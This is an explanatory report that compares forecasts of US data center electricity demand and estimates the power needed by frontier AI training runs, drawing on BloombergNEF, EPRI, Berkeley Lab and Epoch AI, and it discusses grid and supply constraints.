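Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Koomey and colleagues compiled forecasts covering about three quarters of US generation and found that, from 2009 to 2023, they typically exceeded actual demand. But in 2022 utilities expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, and Wilson and colleagues put the growth at 25 GW. Three years of underestimates is weak evidence against more than a decade of overestimates, but those three years include the AI boom.

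The guide itself is now out of date. It treated EPRI's highest 2024 scenario as an extreme case and calculated that, even then, data centers would account for only 25% of the growth in US electricity use from 2020 to 2030. In the utilities' latest forecasts, data centers account for 55% of the growth in peak demand. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one measures total use and the other peak demand, over different periods. But EPRI's highest 2024 scenario is now close to its Low case.

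### BloombergNEF's two numbers, and other forecasts

In July 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF published two figures for US data center capacity that seem to conflict: 194 GW in 2035 and 207 GW in 2033. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) explains that the 194 GW is the firm's base case, a forecast of what developers will actually have running. The 207 GW, which BloombergNEF presents as an upper bound, is the capacity that projected AI chip sales would require the United States to add between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else held up construction.

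The firm puts the gap between the two cases at 63 GW in 2033 and attributes it to energy constraints. Companies could close the gap by buying fewer chips, sending more of them abroad, scrapping old ones sooner or building faster. The 207 GW figure covers only additions since 2023, and only for AI servers, though Utility Dive describes it as total demand in 2033.

The base case for 2030 is 118 GW, 52% higher than the firm's forecast from the previous December. The main reason is another 101 GW of announced projects. Some of those look uncertain because companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. Developers other than Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon now take 8.4 years from early planning to completion, so a typical project they began in 2026 would open around 2034.

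BloombergNEF's last miss was an underestimate, though. US capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% above its forecast. The gap was largest in Texas, which had 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW.

Older forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey have held up fairly well so far. In April 2024 Goldman Sachs projected that data centers' electricity use worldwide would grow by just under 15% a year to 2030, according to Koomey and colleagues. The IEA puts growth in 2025 at 17%. Koomey and colleagues complained, however, that the bank disclosed too little for anyone to check its estimates. Smith and colleagues note that McKinsey's 2024 forecast for the United States is close to Berkeley Lab's current figure of 649 TWh.

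Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centers will use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030, or 14% if their demand grows much faster. Utility Dive reports that S&P, at the top of the range, expects data center demand above 180 GW in 2030.

| Forecast | Published | Figure for 2030, unless noted | Unit | Scope |
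|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, reference case | June 2026 | 649 TWh, 11.8% | Annual use | Excludes cryptocurrency mining |
| EPRI, Low to High | February 2026 | 380 to 790 TWh, 9% to 17% | Annual use | Includes cryptocurrency mining |
| IEA | Early 2025 | 426 TWh | Annual use | US part of a world model |
| Rhodium Group, baseline | April 2026 | 10% | Share of generation | US data centers |
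| BloombergNEF, base case | July 2026 | 118 GW | Installed capacity | What developers can build |
| BloombergNEF, chip scenario | July 2026 | 207 GW by 2033 | Capacity added since 2023 | AI servers only, no other limits |
| Wilson and colleagues | November 2025 | 90 GW | Growth in peak demand since 2025 | Sum of utility forecasts |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from units. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is an average load of 74 GW, or 148 GW of interconnection capacity at the lab's assumed utilization of 50%. In the lab's case with busier inference servers, energy use rises to 782 TWh, but capacity stays at 148 GW because the same machines do the extra work. EPRI's High scenario likewise appears as 94 GW of load in Scott's slides and as 132 GW of IT capacity in the authors' brief.

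Converting BloombergNEF's 118 GW to annual electricity use requires an estimate of how heavily data centers use their capacity. The firm puts data centers at about 5.9% of US electricity today, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). That is roughly 255 TWh, or 62% of what 47 GW of capacity would use at constant full power. At the same 62%, 118 GW would use about 640 TWh in 2030.

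The utilities' 90 GW covers only growth, so today's use has to be added to it. At a load factor of 80%, that growth would bring data centers' total use to about 865 TWh. The 65 GW of growth that Wilson and colleagues find more believable would bring it to about 690 TWh. Forecasts of 65, 118 and 148 GW therefore imply totals within about 50 TWh of one another. Some of that closeness is luck, since changing the assumed utilization by five percentage points would move the estimates by roughly 30 to 65 TWh.

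Data centers' percentage share also depends on the forecast of total US electricity use. Berkeley Lab's 11.8% is 649 TWh divided by NERC's forecast of 5,500 TWh. EPRI's rounded figures imply a total of about 4,200 to 4,700 TWh, which would make the same 649 TWh 14% or 15%. The totals differ mainly because of demand from other users, which would be about 4,850 TWh in 2030 under NERC's forecast but about 3,850 TWh, close to today's level, under EPRI's figures.

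Berkeley Lab's total for U.S. electricity use is probably too high. The lab assumes that NERC's forecast contains the same data center load as its own model. If utilities included more than that, the lab's total includes the excess as other customers' demand. If electricity use grew 2% a year, close to EIA's forecast for the next two years, the country would use about 4,800 TWh in 2030, and data centers' 649 TWh would be 13.5% of that.

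EPRI's highest scenario from 2024 had the same problem. EPRI calculated that data centers would use 9.1% of US electricity in that scenario. Koomey and colleagues put the share at about 8% in their guide because they compared the same data center demand with total demand in a future with many more electric cars and heat pumps.

In 2025 the IEA used a method much like Berkeley Lab's and forecast 426 TWh for the United States in 2030, which Mytton (2026) lists alongside EPRI's range in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Differences in units and totals can't explain the gap of more than 220 TWh between the IEA's forecast and the lab's. Smith and colleagues attribute it to different assumptions about chip and server shipments. They had data through November 2025, and their forecast of server shipments in 2028 was 20% higher than in the lab's previous edition.

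Newer data may not fully explain the gap, because the IEA's 2026 projection for the world is still only 950 TWh. If both that projection and Berkeley Lab's are right, the United States would account for 68% of world use in 2030, up from a bit under half in 2024. The lab's decision to place all custom AI chips in the United States explains little of the gap. In its model, 15% more of those chips adds 15 TWh, so all of them use around 100 TWh, and moving a third of them abroad would narrow the gap by only about 33 TWh.

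EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining, which EIA estimated at about 70 TWh in 2023, and Berkeley Lab doesn't. Subtracting 70 TWh from EPRI's scenarios would still be a mistake, because EPRI's estimate for 2024, 177 to 192 TWh with mining, is no higher than Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh without it. Either EPRI captures little of the mining or its estimate for other data centers is lower. Scope matters more when comparing S&P Global with BloombergNEF. S&P Global counted 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to data centers in 2025, including mining, while BloombergNEF counted 47 GW of capacity.

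Some sources also quote forecasts for the wrong year. The World Resources Institute presents Berkeley Lab's older range for 2028 as a range for 2030. The lab now expects data centers' electricity use to grow by 185 TWh between 2028 and 2030.

The hardest difference to correct for is whether a forecast describes the power companies want or the power they can get. Mytton reads EPRI's scenarios as showing where developers want the grid to expand. That is a fair reading of the High case but less so of the Low case, which consists mostly of buildings already under construction. Berkeley Lab doesn't model shortages of grid power, so in its forecast every server a company buys is switched on. Only a few utility forecasts account for limits on generation and transmission.

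In Texas, more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection won't have matching generation by 2030, according to the consultancy Ascend Analytics (Wilden 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Chips may also run short. In a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, London Economics International calculated that meeting US data center projections for 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip supply (reported by Utility Dive).

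BloombergNEF's base case allows for energy constraints but still rises from 47 GW to 118 GW in five years, or about 14 GW a year. The firm estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year, and it expects on-site gas plants to supply much of the difference.

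## Estimating the power that frontier AI training will need

Training a large AI model concentrates electricity demand because thousands of chips must work on it at the same time. The power needed for the largest single training run can therefore matter as much to a utility or grid planner as the national total. Forecasters estimate it from the run's total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest models of their time are called frontier models.

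### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, starts its power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just released. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips, using about 4e25 FLOP (a 4 followed by 25 zeros). Each chip needs up to 1,700 W, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, so 16,000 chips need up to about 27 MW.

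The computation in frontier training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace the largest run of 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama's. Epoch AI expected power to grow far less, for three reasons:

- Chips do about 28% more computing per watt each year, or 4 times as much by 2030.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the computing per watt.
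- Training runs get about 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would last 3 times as long.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is close to 6 GW.

Spreading the same training work over more days lowers the power needed but doesn't reduce the total electricity used. Llama's training took 72 days, so the 2030 run, three times as long, would take about 216. At a constant 6 GW, it would use 31 TWh, nearly 5% of what Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to use that year.

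Longer training runs are the least plausible of the three reasons. AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that trains for seven months risks falling behind a competitor that starts later with better chips. If the run had to finish in 100 days, it would need about 13 GW.

The efficiency gains look like a safer assumption. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW of Nvidia's GB200 chips could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, performing 2e29 FLOP in 216 days would take 18.5 GW. Doing it with 6 GW would require chips that do three times as much computing per watt. Efficiency would have to improve by about 25% a year for five years, slightly slower than the past trend.

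The estimate depends most on the assumption that computation grows fourfold each year. With threefold growth from 2024 on, the 2030 run would need only about 1 GW. Fourfold growth would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the servers for a 10 GW cluster would cost about $150 billion and the buildings another $90 billion.

### How much power one company could get

Epoch AI then asked whether anyone could supply 6 GW. It thought a single campus would likely be able to get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The low end was based on Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, and the high end on a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. Even with 5 GW, a training run would have to last more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP.

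A company that linked several sites could get more. Epoch AI's central estimate for such a network takes five steps:

1. US data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average, and probably used 40% to 60% of their capacity, so their capacity was about 40 GW.
2. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW in 2030.
3. Data centers that don't run AI would grow 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW.
4. That leaves 30 GW for AI.
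5. The largest company might hold a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one run, which makes 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The 30 GW is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to changes in either. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, the run would get about 3 GW, and at 20% it would get about 15 GW. Epoch AI's full range was 2 to 45 GW.

Two years later, the 30 GW looks too low. AI data centers worldwide had about that much capacity by the end of 2025, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. The 80% looks too high. Ostrovsky shows that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research computing. This evidence is indirect, because a company that put 80% of its machines on one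 run for three months would have used only 20% of the year's computing on it. If the largest company held a third of 100 GW and gave a quarter of its share to one run, the run would get about 8 GW, the same as the 2024 estimate, because the larger capacity offsets the smaller share.

Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and Epoch AI has worked through an example of a 10 GW training run split between 23 distant sites. Each site would be next to an existing gas plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber-optic ring would connect them. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, then the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model. A batch takes about five seconds and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so training takes at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of the buildings. Epoch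 AI still expects companies to prefer big single campuses where they can get the power, because a distributed run is harder to engineer and needs permits in many places.

In 2024 Epoch AI also estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
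| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Delays inside the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. The estimated ranges for these limits overlap so much that the order is only a best guess.

### The 2025 forecast of 4 to 16 GW

Epoch AI redid the calculation a year later for EPRI in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which put the largest training runs at 100 to 150 MW each and forecast 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The 150 MW figure is for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis.

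The method is the same division as before, with yearly growth rates:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Computation is assumed to grow 4.2-fold a year, efficiency by 33% to 52%, and the duration of training runs by only 10% to 20%, because it also seemed doubtful that runs could keep getting longer at the old pace. The extremes of these ranges imply that power grows between 2.3-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Five years of growth at those rates from Grok's 150 MW would give about 10 to 29 GW, well above the published range.

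The appendix explains the difference. The projection starts from a trend line fitted to the five largest models at each date, not from Grok. The line was raised somewhat to approximate the biggest runs, which gives about 80 MW for the start of 2025. Growth rates were then drawn at random from their ranges, and most of the results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year. At those rates, 80 MW grows to between 4.1 GW and 16.4 GW in 2030.

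Starting from a trend line is reasonable, since one unusually large run can distort a forecast that compounds for five years. It also looks like the better choice so far. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's data on individual models. As of August 2026, the largest run with an estimate was still only just over 100 MW, while even the lower trend line would have reached nearly 300 MW by then. But companies now disclose little about how they train their models, so larger runs may be missing from the data.

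One weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the three growth rates affect one another. If training runs stop getting longer, a company may accept slower growth in computation instead of building a bigger cluster. In a separate count of AI supercomputers, which measures their power directly, power grew 1.95-fold a year. At that rate, 80 MW would grow to only 2.3 GW in 2030.

EPRI forecast growth from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030 for all US AI data centers. The 5 GW was half of a rough world estimate of 10 GW. Extrapolating chip production gave 70 GW for 2030, extrapolating installed Nvidia chips gave 60 GW, and extrapolating spending by the big cloud companies gave 50 GW, or 30 GW with a more cautious spending forecast. The starting point was probably too low, because world capacity would have had to triple in a year to get from 10 GW to the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated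 for the end of 2025, although the later figure also includes a larger allowance for cooling and other equipment.

### What companies have built

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the critical IT capacity of large AI sites, which it calls IT power. These were the largest in operation in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner | IT power | Computing power, in H100 equivalents |
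|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its capacity estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. It also finds that AI sites typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity, more than the 50% of interconnection capacity that Berkeley Lab assumes for data centers in general.

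None of these figures is the power of a training run. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic), and a site may also run finished models for customers. The table does show that a single site could already power a 1 GW training run, which EPRI's paper projected for around 2028.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 (doubling every ten months), while the record for computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). The ratio implies that sites get about 43% more computing power per watt each year, close to the 40% improvement that EPRI's paper reports for leading chips.

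If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 7 GW by the end of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW and OpenAI's site in New Mexico 1,750 MW. A larger site could still appear, because Epoch AI includes planned sites only after construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to operation in under two years. But to match the trend, it would have to be three times as large as anything now under construction.

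Announced capacity is much larger than this. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, all in Abilene, and was projected to have more than 9 GW in 2029. Abilene has since grown to 824 MW, or perhaps 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling included. EPRI's August 2025 paper listed a plan for 1.2 GW there in 2026, so that plan is nearly on schedule. The paper also listed Microsoft's Wisconsin site at 1.5 GW and described it as "possibly canceled or delayed," but it is now the largest site in development.

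### Three projections made to argue for something

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a single training cluster could cost over a trillion dollars and draw 100 GW by 2030. He assumed that training clusters would keep growing tenfold every two years, from 100 MW in 2024 to 1 GW in 2026 and 10 GW in 2028. A 100 GW cluster would use more than 20% of US electricity generation, which averages about 477 GW. In the essays, he urges the United States to build these clusters quickly and domestically, and he started an investment firm that bets on AI.

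The main objection to Aschenbrenner's projection is that it assumes power use grows as fast as computing power, which leaves no room for more efficient chips. With the efficiency gains in EPRI's paper, the same computing in 2030 would need 8 to 18 GW. Still, Aschenbrenner projected 1 GW and a million H100 equivalents for 2026, and Colossus 2 has passed both. It is a shared site, though, and not a single training cluster. The 10 GW he projected for 2028 looks out of reach on one campus, and even a network of sites would have to include most of the capacity Stargate plans for 2029.

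Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It extrapolated the growth in power used by single training runs to about 5 GW, allowed for several companies training at that scale, and roughly doubled the total to cover running the models. Fifty gigawatts at full power would be about 10% of average US generation. Anthropic needs this capacity itself and was asking the government for faster permits. It also argues on strategic grounds, in *2028* (2026), that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI.

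These figures describe what the industry needs in order to lead, which may differ from what it will build. The 5 GW training runs are 2.5 to 5 times the size projected for 2028 in EPRI's paper. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had predicted runs of that size for 2027, which EPRI noted would be much faster than the historical trend. The national total of 50 GW now looks more realistic. If world capacity grows from 30 GW at the end of 2025 by the 25 GW a year that memory production can support, and half of it is in the United States, the country would have 40 GW at the end of 2027 and could plausibly reach 50 GW during 2028.

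RAND, a nonprofit research organization that works largely for the US government, projected in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. EPRI reports that RAND started from 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025 and used Epoch AI's figure of 70% yearly growth in chip production. RAND doesn't sell chips or power, but it wrote the paper to warn policymakers that companies would build data centers abroad if they couldn't get electricity at home.

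The 70% figure is an estimate of how fast production could grow, so using it to forecast demand assumes that every chip finds a buyer and a site with enough power to run it. This assumption hardly matters for 2027, because going from 30 GW to 68 GW in two years means adding 19 GW a year, which the memory supply allows. Reaching 327 GW three years later would mean adding 86 GW a year, more than three times what the memory supply currently allows.

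### Whether power supply will hold training back

Grid connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. In *US Grid Constraints*, written for SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later delay it to 2029, often without penalty. They estimate that the grid's spare capacity, after peak demand and required reserves, will fall below zero by 2027. The capacity auction for 2027/2028 left the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest with reserves of 14.4%, which is 6.5 GW short of its 20% target.

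New power plants won't close the gap quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. They put the wait for a gas turbine at three to four years, about twice the normal time. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Until at least the end of 2027, the memory-chip shortage also limits how much power AI companies can use.

Developers are responding by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site generation to power data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. SemiAnalysis expects more than 40 GW in the United States by 2028, and thinks on-site power will supply well over half of the data centers that open from then on.

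Part of this gap may exist because the two estimates measure different things. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that its developer must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site's load. If the 40 GW refers to generating equipment, it would serve a load of about 24 to 31 GW, which overlaps with the IEA's range but is two years earlier.

The rest of the difference comes from how much each expects companies to build. SemiAnalysis expects US data centers to add 84 GW in 2030 alone, while BloombergNEF's base case has only 118 GW in total. SemiAnalysis also sells the models behind its forecast to companies in this market. The IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of planned US on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building, so the IEA's lower range is safer to use. But SemiAnalysis has a good point about equipment. Makers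 of fuel cells and gas engines have filled much of the gap left by the big turbine manufacturers, and developers overcame the turbine shortage more easily than many had feared.

Epoch AI has become less worried about power since 2024, mainly because power costs less than the chips it runs. In 2024 it estimated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. A company that can afford the chips can usually pay extra for electricity, as xAI did when it used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

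Grids may also have more spare capacity than their reserve margins indicate, because operators build for a few hours of extreme demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth, by using less at peak times. Few data centers do this yet, but a training run of 4 to 8 GW needs only a small part of that capacity, and its owner can spread it over several grids. Power shortages are therefore more likely to slow the overall growth of AI data centers than to stop the largest training run.
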